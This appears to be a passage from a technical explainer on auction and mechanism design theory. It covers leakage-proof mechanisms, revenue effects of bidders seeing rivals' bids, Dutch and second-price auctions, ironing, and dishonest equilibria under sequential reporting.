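A mechanism's prescribed play is leakage-proof if and only if it is a sequential posterior equilibrium (their Theorem 3). To see why leakage-proofness implies the inequality, suppose everyone knows that player 1 sees all simultaneous moves and that nobody else sees any. A leakage-proof mechanism must have an equilibrium for this case in which player 1 ignores what she sees, so she cannot gain by reacting, as the inequality requires. The same argument applies to each of the other players.

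This step assumes that the others continue as prescribed if player 1 departs from her strategy. They do, because Häfner and colleagues first remove from the game every move that no type makes in the prescribed play. Any remaining departure is something another type of player 1 might have done, so the others have no reason to respond differently.

For the other direction, suppose that the inequality holds for players who see everything, and consider a player who sees only some of the simultaneous moves. For each combination of moves she does not see, the inequality implies that she could not gain by reacting if she saw them too. Her actual beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs she would have in these cases. Any plan she can carry out with a partial view, she could also carry out with a full view by ignoring the rest. The weighted average of the inequalities therefore shows that she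 cannot gain by reacting to the part she sees. It does not matter whether she knows who else can look, because the others ignore what they see.

To complete the equilibrium, Häfner and colleagues must also specify what a player does after deviating from her own prescribed strategy. They treat all the prescribed moves as chance moves and take a sequential equilibrium of the remaining decisions.

The yes-or-no vote on the joint venture satisfies the condition, even though both partners vote at the same time, because neither would want to change her vote after seeing the other's.

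### Leaked types and leaked actions

The following table compares leakage-proofness with the two more familiar conditions:

| Game and prescribed play | Dominant strategies | Ex-post equilibrium | Leakage-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction with private values, honest bids | yes | yes | yes |
| Sale with interdependent values, honest reports, winner pays 1½ times the lower report | no | yes | yes |
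| Vote on the joint venture, yes from 0.4 upwards | no | no | yes |
| Dutch auction, one bidder asked at a time | no | no | yes |
| Matching pennies, fair coin tosses | no | yes | no |
| First-price sealed auction, bids of half the value | no | no | no |

If honesty is a dominant strategy, a player who sees the others' reports has no reason to change hers, so every DIC mechanism is leakage-proof. The second row is the earlier sale of a painting worth a bidder's own type plus half of her rival's. Honesty can hurt a bidder who sees her rival's report only if the rival has lied. The sale is still leakage-proof because leakage-proofness, like EPIC, only requires a player's strategy to be best when the others follow theirs.

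More generally, an ex-post equilibrium is leakage-proof if no player randomises. Suppose a player could gain, at some point that the prescribed play can reach, by reacting to the others' simultaneous moves. Her gain is an average over the types the others might have, so she must gain against at least one list of types. Since the others do not randomise, that list and the earlier moves determine everything they do, including the moves she would see. For that list, she can therefore work out in advance what she would see and how she would react, and follow the resulting plan without seeing anything. Against that list, the plan gives her the same gain in the original game. This contradicts ex-post equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her strategy, whatever the others' types.

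This argument fails if the others randomise, because their types no longer determine their moves. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads or tails with equal probability and expects zero. Neither has a private type for the other to learn, so the equilibrium is trivially an ex-post one. But if player 1 sees player 2's coin before choosing, she matches it and wins 1 every time.

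The Dutch auction shows that leakage-proofness does not imply EPIC. If the seller offers each price to one bidder at a time, there are no simultaneous moves to leak. But a bidder with a value of 60 who learned that her rival's value was 40 would let the price fall well below 30 before accepting.

EPIC protects a mechanism against leaks of types, while leakage-proofness protects it against leaks of actions. A seller can rely on a Dutch auction if she fears only that someone will intercept bids, but not if she suspects that one bidder has learned another's valuation. When players do not randomise, leakage-proofness is the weaker requirement because an action never reveals more than the type behind it, and often reveals less.

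Leakage-proofness is the weaker requirement, so it can allow better outcomes. When the seller speaks first in Myerson's trading example, the plan is not ex-post incentive compatible (EPIC), because an eager seller who knew that the buyer was eager would lie. But the plan is leakage-proof, since the traders speak in turn, and it yields larger gains from trade than any simultaneous plan that remains incentive compatible when either trader can see the other's report.

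### When dominant strategies cost the seller nothing

In many auctions, a seller who fears leaks can insist on dominant strategies without giving up any expected revenue. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved in 2010 that, for the sale of one object to bidders with independent private values, every Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism has a dominant-strategy incentive-compatible counterpart that gives each type of each bidder the same interim payoff. In 2013, Alex Gershkov, Jacob Goeree, Alexey Kushnir, Benny Moldovanu and Xianwen Shi extended this to a wide class of problems in which each player's type is a single number and her payoff is linear in it. In these settings, leakage-proof mechanisms cannot earn more than dominant-strategy ones, although they may be simpler or more familiar.

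The equivalence can fail when bidders want several units. Häfner and colleagues use an example from Gershkov and his co-authors in which a seller must sell two identical units to two bidders. Each bidder is equally likely to be one of three types, independently of the other:

| Type | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

The types are ordered, since a higher type never values a unit less, but no single number describes how they differ in the way the equivalence theorem requires. Going from low to middle raises only the value of the first unit, while going from middle to high raises the value of both. The highest expected revenue is 191/45 (about 4.24) for BIC mechanisms and 38/9 (about 4.22) for DIC ones.

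### Four public questions

Häfner and colleagues constructed a leakage-proof mechanism that earns the full 191/45. The seller asks up to four questions, and both bidders hear every answer:

1. Bidder 1, are you the high type?
2. Bidder 2, are you the high type?
3. If bidder 1 said no to the first question: bidder 1, are you the middle type?
4. If bidder 2 said no to the second question: bidder 2, are you the middle type?

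A bidder who says no twice counts as low. The answers determine who gets the units and what the bidders pay on average, with bidder 1's payment first:

| | Bidder 2 low | Bidder 2 middle | Bidder 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1 low** | both units to either bidder, with probability ½ each; 1 and 1 | both units to either bidder, with probability ½ each; 1 and 1 | both units to bidder 2; 0 and 8 |
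| **Bidder 1 middle** | both units to bidder 1 with probability 2/5, otherwise to bidder 2; 1/5 and 6/5 | one unit each; 2 and 7/5 | both units to bidder 2; 0 and 7/5 |
| **Bidder 1 high** | both units to bidder 1; 2 and 0 | both units to bidder 1; 8 and 0 | one unit each; 5 and 5 |

The payments in the nine cells add up to 191/5. Since each cell has probability 1/9, honest answers give the seller 191/45.

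If bidder 1 is the middle type and both bidders have denied being high, then at the third question she thinks bidder 2 is equally likely to be low or middle.

- If she says no, she gets both units half the time and pays 1 on average, so she expects ½·3 − 1 = ½ against either type.
- If she says yes, she expects (2/5)·3 − 1/5 = 1 against a low bidder 2, and 2 − 2 = 0 against a middle one. The average is again ½.

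She is therefore willing to say yes. A low bidder 1 strictly prefers to say no, because her expected payoff is 0 from no and −1/5 from yes. But a middle bidder 1 who already knew bidder 2's answer to the fourth question would say yes if bidder 2 were low and no if bidder 2 were middle, so her honesty depends on answering before bidder 2 does.

The second question requires the opposite order. Suppose bidder 2 is the high type and bidder 1 has just denied being high, so bidder 1 is equally likely to be low or middle.

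- If bidder 2 says yes, she gets both units. She pays 8 if bidder 1 turns out to be low and 7/5 if he turns out to be middle, so her payoff is 0 or 33/5, with an average of 33/10.
- If she says no, her best answer to the fourth question gives her 3 against a low bidder 1 and 18/5 against a middle one. The average is again 33/10.

If bidder 1 had already answered the third question, bidder 2 would deny being high whenever bidder 1 was low. Having bidder 1 report his full type before bidder 2 reports hers would therefore fail with these payments. Each bidder has to reveal part of their type before learning the rest of the other's, and alternating questions make this possible without secrecy.

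The remaining comparisons work the same way. Every type at least breaks even on average by taking part. Because bidders answer one at a time, no information can leak beyond what the mechanism already makes public.

### Where the extra revenue comes from

The source of the difference between 191/45 and 38/9 becomes clear from virtual values, which are what the seller can expect to earn from giving a unit to each type after allowing for the rent she must leave to higher types. If type s has probability fˢ and the types up to and including s have total probability Fˢ, its virtual values for the two units are

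φˢ = θˢ − ((1 − Fˢ)/fˢ)·(θˢ⁺¹ − θˢ),

and for the highest type they equal the values themselves. In the example, they are (−1, 1) for the low type, (−1, −1) for the middle type and (5, 3) for the high type. Selling both units to a low bidder is therefore worth 0 to the seller, and selling both to a middle bidder is worth −2. When a low bidder meets a middle one, the seller would like to give both units to the low one.

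In a DIC mechanism, the middle type must be at least as likely as the low type to get a unit against every possible report by the other bidder. In a BIC mechanism, this has to hold only on average. The mechanism with the four questions meets only the average condition. Against a low bidder 2, a middle bidder 1 gets the units with probability 2/5, whereas a low bidder 1 gets them with probability 1/2. A middle bidder 1 accepts this because she is certain to get a unit against a middle bidder 2.

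If the seller changes 2/5 to ½ and adjusts the payments, honesty becomes a dominant strategy and the expected revenue is exactly 38/9. The whole gap comes from moving both units from a middle bidder 1 to a low bidder 2 with an extra probability of 1/10, in one of nine equally likely cases, which is worth (1/9)·(1/10)·2 = 1/45. (This breakdown is an original calculation from the published numbers.) The gap is only about half a per cent of revenue, but it proves that requiring dominant strategies can reduce the seller's revenue when requiring leakage-proofness does not.

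The example also depends on the seller having to sell both units. If she could keep them, she would sell only to high types, charging 8 for the pair when one bidder is high and 5 for each unit when both are. She would earn 42/9, and honesty would be a dominant strategy.

### How far the result extends

Häfner and colleagues state that a seller with two units and two bidders can always earn the best BIC revenue by asking public questions if the bidders' types are drawn independently from the same distribution over three ordered types and no type values the second unit more than the first. This holds whether or not she may keep units. Adding a fourth type, a third bidder or a third unit can make that revenue unattainable with public questions. With four types, letting bidders randomise their public answers sometimes recovers the lost revenue, but not always. Leakage therefore reduces what a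 seller can earn in some auctions, even if she uses the best mechanism available.

Their Proposition 3 gives a condition under which the best BIC revenue is attainable with dominant strategies, and so without any risk from leaks, for any number of bidders, units and types. The condition requires each bidder's types to be ordered so that a higher type values every unit at least as much as a lower type does, and the virtual values to be in the same order.

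To prove this, Häfner and colleagues let the seller choose, for each list of reports, the allocation with the highest total virtual value, breaking ties in a fixed order. Because virtual values rise with type, a bidder who reports a higher type never gets fewer units. The seller charges each bidder the value of her units minus a rent. From one type to the next, the rent rises by how much more the higher type values the lower type's units than the lower type does. With these payments, truthful reporting is best for each bidder whatever the others report, and no BIC mechanism can earn more.

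The three-type example violates the condition because the virtual value of the second unit falls from 1 for the low type to −1 for the middle type. If the middle type valued the units at 2 and 2 instead of 2 and 1, the virtual values for the low, middle and high types would be (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (5, 3). Neither unit's virtual value would then fall from one type to the next, so the seller could use dominant strategies without losing revenue.

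A seller can allocate several units efficiently despite leaks. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction, gives the units to the bidders who value them most and charges each bidder the loss her presence causes the others. Honesty is a dominant strategy, so the mechanism is leakage-proof, but it may raise less revenue than other efficient mechanisms. Häfner and colleagues proved that if any auction achieves a given efficient allocation and the highest revenue compatible with it under every pattern of leakage, then a leakage-proof auction does too.

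## Selling one object when bids can be seen

A seller with one object can protect herself fully against leaked bids by choosing the right auction, but in an ordinary first-price auction a single leak can cost her a quarter of her revenue.

### A first-price auction with one watcher

Two bidders have independent private values, each equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If neither can see the other's bid, each bids half her value in equilibrium. The bidder with the higher value wins and pays her bid. The higher value is 2/3 on average, so the seller receives 1/3 on average.

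Now suppose that bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid b before he bids, and that he wins ties. He matches b whenever his value is at least b, so bidder 1 wins with probability b. She maximises b(v − b) by bidding v/2. If bidder 2 could not see her bid, she would maximise 2b(v − b), which also gives v/2. The leak halves her chance of winning with any bid up to ½ but does not change her best bid, so she bids half her value whether or not she knows that bidder 2 can see it.

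The winner now pays v₁/2 whoever wins, so the seller expects 1/4. Bidder 2 wins whenever his value is at least half of bidder 1's. With probability 1/4 his value lies between half of hers and the whole of it, and the object then goes to the wrong bidder. The expected payoffs, an original calculation like the other figures for this example, are:

| | No leak | Bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid |
|---|---|---|
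| **Seller** | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Bidder 1** | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| **Bidder 2** | 1/6 | 7/24 |
| **Total** | 2/3 | 5/8 |

Bidder 2 gains 1/8, while the seller and bidder 1 together lose 1/6. The difference, 1/24, is value lost because the object sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less.

The leak still lowers revenue when the seller sets a reserve price. Without leaks, the best reserve is ½, which raises revenue to 5/12. With the leak, a bidder 1 whose value is at least ½ bids exactly ½, and bidder 2 matches that bid if his value is also at least ½. The seller gets ½ unless both values are below ½, so she earns 3/8 on average. A seller who knows about the leak can raise the reserve to about 0.58, but she still earns only about 0.385.

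Sellers sometimes create this situation on purpose by giving one bidder a right of first refusal, which lets him match the best offer. Häfner and colleagues note that such rights are common in procurement and between landlords and tenants.

### How fear of a leak changes bids

Porter and Shoham (2004), in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, studied first-price auctions in which each of N bidders can look at the others' bids with the same probability, independently of the rest. A bidder who cannot look wins only if her bid exceeds the bids of all the others who cannot look and the values of all those who can. If values are uniformly distributed, she should still bid (N − 1)/N of her value, as she would if nobody could look. This remains her best bid if her rivals bid larger shares of their values for some other reason, even if they bid more than the object is worth to them.

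This stability depends on the distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that a rival's value is at most v, and let f be its density. A bidder who is certain that her only rival can see her bid maximises (v − b)F(b), so her bid satisfies

v = b + F(b)/f(b).

A bidder may do best to bid less when a rival can see her bid, even though that rival is harder to beat. Her best bid depends on how much a slightly higher bid improves her chances of winning, in proportion to what they already are. Porter and Shoham proved that, when F/f is increasing, a bidder whose rivals all bid their full values bids more than in the ordinary equilibrium if F/f curves upwards, the same if it is a straight line, and less if it curves downwards.

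For example, if F(v) = (v² + v)/2, a bidder with value 1 bids 0.583 when she thinks her rival cannot see her bid and 0.577 when she is sure he can. If F(v) = (3v − v²)/2, she bids 0.417 when she thinks he cannot see it and 0.451 when she is sure he can. Arozamena and Weinschelbaum (2009), in *The effect of corruption on bidding behavior in first-price auctions*, found the same three possibilities when the agent running the auction may be corrupt, and extended their results to rights of first refusal.

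The seller loses most when some bidders can see others' bids and some cannot. With uniformly distributed values, her loss is greatest when the probability that a bidder can look is ½. Porter and Shoham calculated that she then loses 12 per cent of her revenue with two bidders, 4 per cent with five and 1.8 per cent with ten. If every bidder can look and revise, they outbid one another until only one remains, and her expected revenue is the same as without leaks.

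### Why a second-price auction is unaffected

Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction, so bidder 2 gains nothing from seeing bidder 1's bid. That bid sets the price bidder 2 would pay, and if he bids his true value, he already buys exactly when his value exceeds that bid. With uniform values, the seller's expected revenue is still 1/3, or 5/12 with a reserve price of ½.

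If the seller in a second-price auction reads the bids before the auction closes, she can enter a false bid just below the highest one and make the winner pay almost everything he offered. Suppose that bidders think she will do this with probability p. Porter and Shoham found that, with uniform values, each of N bidders then bids (N − 1)/(N − 1 + p) of his value. With two bidders and p = ½, this suspicion alone reduces an honest seller's revenue by a third, compared with a 12 per cent loss in a first-price auction in which each bidder can see the other's bid half the time.

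### Why first-price and Dutch auctions part company

Without leaks, a Dutch auction is strategically equivalent to a first-price auction. In both, a bidder chooses one number, the price she will pay if she wins, and nothing she learns as the price falls in the Dutch auction gives her a reason to change it.

A bidder in a first-price auction submits her bid before the sale is settled, so a rival who sees it can still respond. In a Dutch auction, she reveals the price she is willing to bid only when she accepts it, which ends the sale.

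The auctioneer must, however, approach one bidder at a time. Suppose instead that both bidders can claim the object at each price, that bidder 2 can see whether bidder 1 is claiming it at that moment, and that he wins ties. He then has no reason to claim first, so he waits for bidder 1 to claim and takes the object from her if it is worth the price to him. She gets it at price b only if his value is below b, so with uniform values she claims it at half her value and the seller expects 1/4, as in the leaky first-price auction. If the auctioneer offers each price to bidder 1 and waits for her answer before turning to bidder 2, he cannot react to a simultaneous claim.

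Häfner and colleagues give a general method for constructing such auctions. For a small example, let each bidder's value be 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of the other's, and let bidder 1 win ties. The seller makes up to three offers in public:

1. She offers the object to bidder 1 at 5/2.
2. If bidder 1 refuses, she offers it to bidder 2 at 3.
3. If bidder 2 refuses, she offers it to bidder 1 at 2.

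If bidder 1 has value 3, she gains ½ by accepting the first offer. Accepting the third offer instead would gain her 1, but half the time bidder 2 will have already bought the object, so waiting also gives her an expected gain of ½, and she is willing to accept at once. If bidder 2 has value 3, he gains zero whether or not he buys at 3, so he is willing to buy. Reducing every price by the same small amount would make both strictly prefer to accept. If bidder 1 has value 2, she refuses the first offer and accepts the third. If bidder 2 has value 2, he refuses his only offer.

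The seller sells to bidder 1 at 5/2 with probability ½, to bidder 2 at 3 with probability ¼, and to bidder 1 at 2 with probability ¼. Her expected revenue is 5/4 + 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/2.

No auction can earn more than 5/2 in expectation, with or without leaks. Myerson proved that the maximum expected revenue is the expected highest virtual value among the bidders, counting it as zero when it is negative. Here the virtual value of 2 is 2 − 1 = 1, and the virtual value of 3 is 3. At least one bidder has value 3 with probability ¾, so the maximum is ¾·3 + ¼·1 = 5/2.

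In the direct mechanism with the same outcomes, both bidders report their values at the same time. If bidder 1 reports 3, she pays 5/2 whatever bidder 2 reports. Reporting truthfully is an equilibrium as long as the reports stay private. But if bidder 1 has value 3 and sees that bidder 2 has reported 2, she will also report 2, win the tie and pay ½ less.

The seller can prevent this with different payments. Suppose the winner pays the lowest value she could have reported and still won. Bidder 1 then pays 2 if bidder 2 reports 2, and 3 if bidder 2 reports 3. If her value is 3, she pays 5/2 on average, as before, but honesty is now a dominant strategy. Bidder 2 wins only when he reports 3 and bidder 1 reports 2, and he pays 3 because he would have lost the tie if he had reported 2.

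An ordinary second-price auction would charge him 2 and earn only 9/4 in total. Häfner and colleagues state that a second-price auction with the best reserve and fixed tie-breaking maximises revenue when the bidders' values have the same regular distribution. With finitely many possible values, this is true only if the winner pays the lowest possible value he could have bid and still won.

### A Dutch auction for any distribution

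The method works for any number of bidders, even if their values have different distributions. The seller begins with a revenue-maximising rule for awarding the object and a fixed order for breaking ties. For each type r of each bidder, she calculates the probability Q(r) that this type wins and her expected payment M(r) in the best private direct mechanism. The offer meant for that type has the price

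β(r) = M(r)/Q(r).

The seller then makes the offers one at a time, starting with the types that have the highest virtual value. Each bidder gets their own price, so prices need not fall from one offer to the next. In the example, the seller makes bidder 1 an early offer that is lower than bidder 2's, because bidder 1 would turn down a price of 3 and wait for a price of 2.

To see why the bidders follow the plan, note that a bidder's only choice is which offer to accept first, if any. If a bidder with value v plans to accept the offer meant for type r, she gets the object with probability Q(r) and expects

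Q(r)·(v − β(r)) = vQ(r) − M(r).

This is what she would expect from reporting r in the private direct mechanism. Since that mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), accepting the offer meant for her own type is optimal. Her plan also remains optimal as the auction proceeds. Only one sequence of refusals leads to any given offer, so a different plan that did better from that point on would also have done better from the start.

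### The most that a seller can earn

Häfner and colleagues used the idea of a lowest-rent schedule to prove what any auction can earn under leakage. They first fix an allocation rule, which specifies who gets the object for each list of types, but not what anyone pays. Let a bidder's possible values be θ₁ < θ₂ < … , and let Qₛ be the probability that type s wins under the rule. A bidder with value θₛ can always behave as the next lower type would. She then wins with probability Qₛ₋₁, pays what that type pays, and values each win θₛ − θₛ₋₁ more. Her interim payoff Uₛ must therefore satisfy

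Uₛ ≥ Uₛ₋₁ + (θₛ − θₛ₋₁)·Qₛ₋₁.

The lowest type will take part only if she expects at least zero. Adding up the steps gives the least that the seller can leave to type s:

Rₛ = (θ₂ − θ₁)·Q₁ + (θ₃ − θ₂)·Q₂ + … + (θₛ − θₛ₋₁)·Qₛ₋₁.

In the Dutch auction with values 2 and 3, this is (3 − 2)·½ = ½ for bidder 1 with value 3, and zero for every other type. Each type gets exactly this amount.

A bidder who can see others' bids can also imitate a lower type by doing what that type would do after seeing the same things, so her payoff cannot fall below Rₛ either. If the object always goes where the rule requires, anything the bidders gain above these minimum rents comes out of the seller's revenue. The seller earns the most the rule allows only if every type of each bidder gets exactly her minimum rent, regardless of what that bidder can see.

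This fixes each type's interim payoff, so Häfner and colleagues can derive their Theorem 2 from their general theorem that only leakage-proof mechanisms guarantee fixed interim payoffs under every pattern of leakage. If an auction follows the rule and earns the highest revenue compatible with it under every pattern of leakage, it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with the same allocation and revenue once the seller removes moves that nobody uses. Conversely, every leakage-proof equilibrium that follows the rule and leaves bidders only the lowest rents earns that revenue under every pattern.

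Theorem 2 requires bidders' types to be independent, but it allows interdependent values and sales of several objects. The types may then have no natural order, so the lowest rent needs a more general definition. This definition uses an arrow from each type r to each type s, labelled with how much more s would expect to gain from what r receives than r does. The lowest rent of type s is the largest total along any chain of arrows that ends at s, or zero if no chain has a positive total. Payments exist that make the rule BIC if and only if no closed loop of arrows has a positive total.

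Their Corollary 1 applies the theorem to efficient auctions of one object and reaches the same conclusion as for efficient sales of several units. Under every pattern of leakage, a second-price auction earns the most revenue possible with its efficient allocation if ties are broken by a fixed rule and the winner pays the lowest value that would still have won.

The rule for ties must be part of the allocation rule, because otherwise leaks can change who benefits from a tie without affecting efficiency or revenue. Häfner and colleagues give an example in which each of two bidders has value 5 with probability 1/5 and value 1 with probability 4/5. Before bidding, they play rock-paper-scissors for priority. Priority helps to settle ties and lowers the price for a bidder with value 5 who beats one with value 1. She pays 1 if she won the game, 3 if it was a draw and 5 if she lost.

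A bidder who can see the other's hand always wins the game. The object still goes to a bidder with the highest value, and the seller still earns 9/5, the maximum, because she recovers from one bidder what she loses on the other. But a bidder with value 5 expects a payoff of 16/5 if she can look, 8/5 if neither can, and nothing if only her rival can. The auction is efficient and optimal under every pattern of leakage. Its equilibrium without leaks is not leakage-proof, however, because a bidder who sees the other's hand will not choose her own at random.

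According to their Proposition 1, the highest revenue from selling one object is the same under every pattern of leakage as it is without leaks. Myerson's upper limit on revenue still applies because the lowest rents do not depend on what bidders see, and the Dutch auction reaches that limit. The proposition also applies Theorem 2 to the revenue-maximizing allocation rules. Any auction that earns the maximum under every pattern of leakage, and follows the same one of these rules throughout, must have a leakage-proof equilibrium.

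### When a reserve price is not enough

A distribution is regular if higher values have higher virtual values. When a distribution is not regular, the best allocation rule sometimes treats different values alike, which a second-price auction with a reserve cannot do.

Suppose that each of two bidders has one of three values, drawn independently with these probabilities:

| Value | Probability | Chance of selling to one bidder at this price | Revenue from one bidder | Virtual value | Ironed virtual value |
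|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ¼ | ¼ | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | ¼ | ½ | 5/2 | 2 | 8/3 |
| 4 | ½ | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8/3 |

A type's virtual value is the change in revenue from one bidder when the seller lowers the price just enough to reach that type, divided by the type's probability. Lowering the price from 8 to 5 adds ½ to revenue and reaches a type with probability ¼, so the virtual value of 5 is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. Lowering it from 5 to 4 adds 3/2 and reaches a type with probability ½, so the virtual value of 4 is 3/2 ÷ ½ = 3.

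The seller would therefore rather sell to a bidder with value 4 than to one with value 5. But she cannot give the lower bidder a better chance of winning, because a bidder with value 5 would then pose as one with value 4. The best she can do is treat them alike.

Ironing identifies which types to treat alike. It starts by plotting the revenue from one bidder against the chance of selling and joining the points. Brown University's *Non-regular Distributions & Ironing* (2025) explains that the ironed curve is the smallest concave curve that lies on or above the original. Here it runs straight from a revenue of 2 at a chance of ¼ to a revenue of 4 at a chance of 1, passing above the dip at ½. The slope of this line, 2 ÷ ¾ = 8/3, becomes the virtual value of both 4 and 5. The probability that at least one bidder has value 8 is 7/16, so the highest possible revenue is (7/16)·8 + (9/16)·(8/3) =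 5.

In a second-price auction, a bidder with value 5 always beats one with value 4. Without a reserve, the auction earns only 4.875, even if the winner pays the lowest value that would still have won. A reserve of 5 excludes the most common type and reduces revenue to 4.125.

The Dutch auction earns the full 5. The seller offers the object to bidder 1 at 5, then to bidder 2 at 8, and then to bidder 1 at 4. If bidder 1's value is 8, she gains 3 by accepting at once and expects to gain ¾·4 = 3 by waiting, so she accepts. If her value is 5, she waits for the lower price. Bidder 2 buys only if his value is 8. If his value is 5 and bidder 1's is 4, bidder 1 gets the object, as the best allocation rule requires. The expected revenue is ¼·5 + (3/16)·8 + (9/16)·4 = 5.

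A modified second-price auction can match this. *Optimal Auction Design* already contained the idea, and *Efficient Empirical Revenue Maximization in Single-Parameter Auction Environments* (2016) describes it as a second-price auction with a reserve and ironed intervals. Bids in the same interval count as tied, and ties go to the bidder who comes first in a fixed order. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. In the example, bids of 4 and 5 count as tied. If bidder 1 has value 8, he pays 4 three-quarters of the time and 8 otherwise, which averages to the Dutch price of 5. Bidding honestly is a dominant strategy, so this auction is also leakage-proof.

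The problem also arises with continuous values. *Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (2020) gives an example in which values lie between 1 and 2, with a density of 2 below 4/3 and ½ above it. Every virtual value is positive, so the seller gains nothing from a reserve price. With two bidders, a second-price auction earns 32/27 (about 1.185), while the maximum is 19/16 (1.1875). To earn the maximum, the seller must treat all values between 5/4 and 3/2 alike. (The revenue figures are an original calculation from the published distribution.) The loss is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent in the example with three values.

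Jeong and Pycia (2026), in *First-Price Principle and the Failure of Revenue Equivalence*, proved that first-price auctions can maximise revenue for any distribution, whereas second-price and ascending auctions do so only in the regular case. The seller may need a cap or other limits on bids as well as a reserve. In the example with three values, she could accept only bids of 4 and 44/7 (about 6.29) and toss a coin to break ties. Bidders with values 4 and 5 then bid 4. A bidder with value 8 has an expected surplus of 3/2 from either bid and is willing to choose the higher one. The seller again earns 5 on average. The gap between the two permitted bids keeps a bidder with value 5 from outbidding one with value 4, and the cap keeps a bidder with value 8 from bidding slightly more to avoid a tie.

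This sealed auction earns less if bidder 2 can see bidder 1's bid and she knows it. If his value is 8 and he sees a bid of 4, he prefers to bid 4 as well, because half a chance of gaining 4 is worth more to him than a certain gain of 12/7. Bidder 1 therefore bids 4 whatever her value is, since he will never bid more than she does. The object then always sells at 4, and the seller loses a fifth of her revenue. The seller needs a Dutch auction to protect that revenue. Häfner and colleagues credit Jeong and Pycia with observing that Dutch auctions can maximise revenue where second-price auctions with a reserve cannot.

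### Bidders who wrongly believe they are watched

Proposition 1 assumes that the bidders share correct beliefs about how likely each pattern of leakage is. If those beliefs are wrong, a seller using a first-price auction can earn more than the usual maximum.

In an example by Häfner and colleagues, two bidders have independent values of at least ½, and the probability that a value is at most v is

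F(v) = 1 − 1/(v + ½)².

The best reserve is ½, which excludes no bidder. If the bidders know that nobody can see the bids, a bidder with value v bids (6v + 1)/(4v + 6), and the seller earns the usual maximum of 5/6.

Now suppose that nobody can look, but each bidder is certain that the other will see her bid before responding. She maximises (v − b)F(b), and her bid satisfies

(b + ½)³ + (b + ½) = 2v + 1.

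Every bidder with a value above ½ now bids more than she would without the fear. With a value of 4.5, for instance, she bids 1.5 instead of 1.17. The bidder with the higher value still wins, so the seller collects a higher price from the same winner. Her expected revenue is about 0.94, or 13 per cent above the maximum of 5/6. (Häfner and colleagues proved that it exceeds the maximum, and the exact size is an original calculation.)

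The usual limit fails because it assumes that bidders notice when they could gain by imitating a lower type. Under that limit, a bidder with value 4.5 should get a rent of at least 3.2, but she gets 0.96·(4.5 − 1.5) = 2.88. She would do better to bid less, as lower types do, but she thinks a lower bid would lose too often to a rival who sees it.

A common prior rules this out because a bidder can then be certain of something only if it is true. If bidder 1 is certain that bidder 2 sees her bid, he does see it. He cannot also be certain that she sees his, because each would then have to bid after the other. The seller may therefore collect a high bid from the watched bidder, but the watcher only has to match it. In the example, the price is always the watched bidder's bid, and revenue falls to about 0.79, below the 5/6 that the seller earns when nobody can look. Häfner and colleagues' upper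 limit on revenue implies that, under a common prior, no mixture of patterns lets the seller gain more from bidders who fear being watched than she loses to bidders who can look.

To profit from mistaken fears, the seller also needs to know how they affect the bids. Porter and Shoham found that a watched bidder bids more when F/f curves upwards, as it does in this example. With uniform values, bidders who wrongly thought they were watched would bid as before, and with F(v) = (v² + v)/2 their fears would cost the seller money.

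## Order of moves and unwanted equilibria

When reports meant to be simultaneous leak, the players in effect report in turn. If honesty was a dominant strategy before the leak, it is still an equilibrium. But players who expect others to react to their reports may also reach an equilibrium in which some of them lie.

### Honest rules with dishonest equilibria

Suppose that two bidders with values between 0 and 100 compete for a painting in a second-price auction, and that bidder 2 sees bidder 1's bid before making his own. He bids his value unless her bid is higher, in which case he bids zero. He loses nothing by this, because he would have lost the auction anyway. But bidder 1 then does best to bid more than 100 whatever her value is, since she gets the painting for nothing.

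One can dismiss the sealed auction's bad equilibrium, in which bidder 2 always bids zero, because bidding his value would never earn him less and might earn him more. This objection fails if bidder 1's bid leaks to bidder 2 before he bids. If he then bids zero only when bidder 1's bid exceeds his value, he earns exactly as much as he would by always bidding his value, whatever bidder 1 bids.

Schummer and Velez (2021), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, trace the problem to bossiness, meaning that a bidder can change another's payoff without changing her own. Several well-known rules are not bossy, including median voting and some rules for assigning school places. If the players know one another's preferences, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of reporting in turn under such rules gives everyone the same payoff as honest reporting. Schummer and Velez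 found that this can fail when preferences are private.

In the main example, four players share 4 units of a good. Each wants a particular amount and loses 1 for every unit she gets above or below it. The uniform rule divides the good according to their requests. If the requests add up to more than 4, everyone gets the same share, except that nobody gets more than she asked for. If they add up to less, everyone gets the same share, except that nobody gets less than she asked for. Honesty is a dominant strategy when the players make their requests simultaneously.

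Player 2 wants 1 or 2 units with equal probability. Independently of this, the other three are equally likely to want any of these combinations:

| Player 1 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The players make their requests publicly, in numerical order. In one equilibrium, everyone is honest, with two exceptions: player 1 asks for 2.5 when she wants 3, and player 2 would ask for 2 after any request for 3, even if he wanted only 1.

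Nobody asks for 3 in this equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what player 2 should believe if player 1 does. He believes that player 1 really wants 2, and therefore that players 3 and 4 want 2 as well. In that case everyone will get 1 unit as long as player 2 asks for at least 1, so exaggerating does not make him worse off.

His belief is wrong if player 1 really wants 3, because players 3 and 4 then want nothing. If she honestly asks for 3, he asks for 2 and they get 2 units each, so she falls short by 1. If she asks for 2.5 instead, she gets 2.5 when player 2 wants 1, and 2 when he wants 2. Her average shortfall is then 0.75, so she strictly prefers to lie. Schummer and Velez checked that the equilibrium is sequential and passes the usual tests that rule out unreasonable beliefs.

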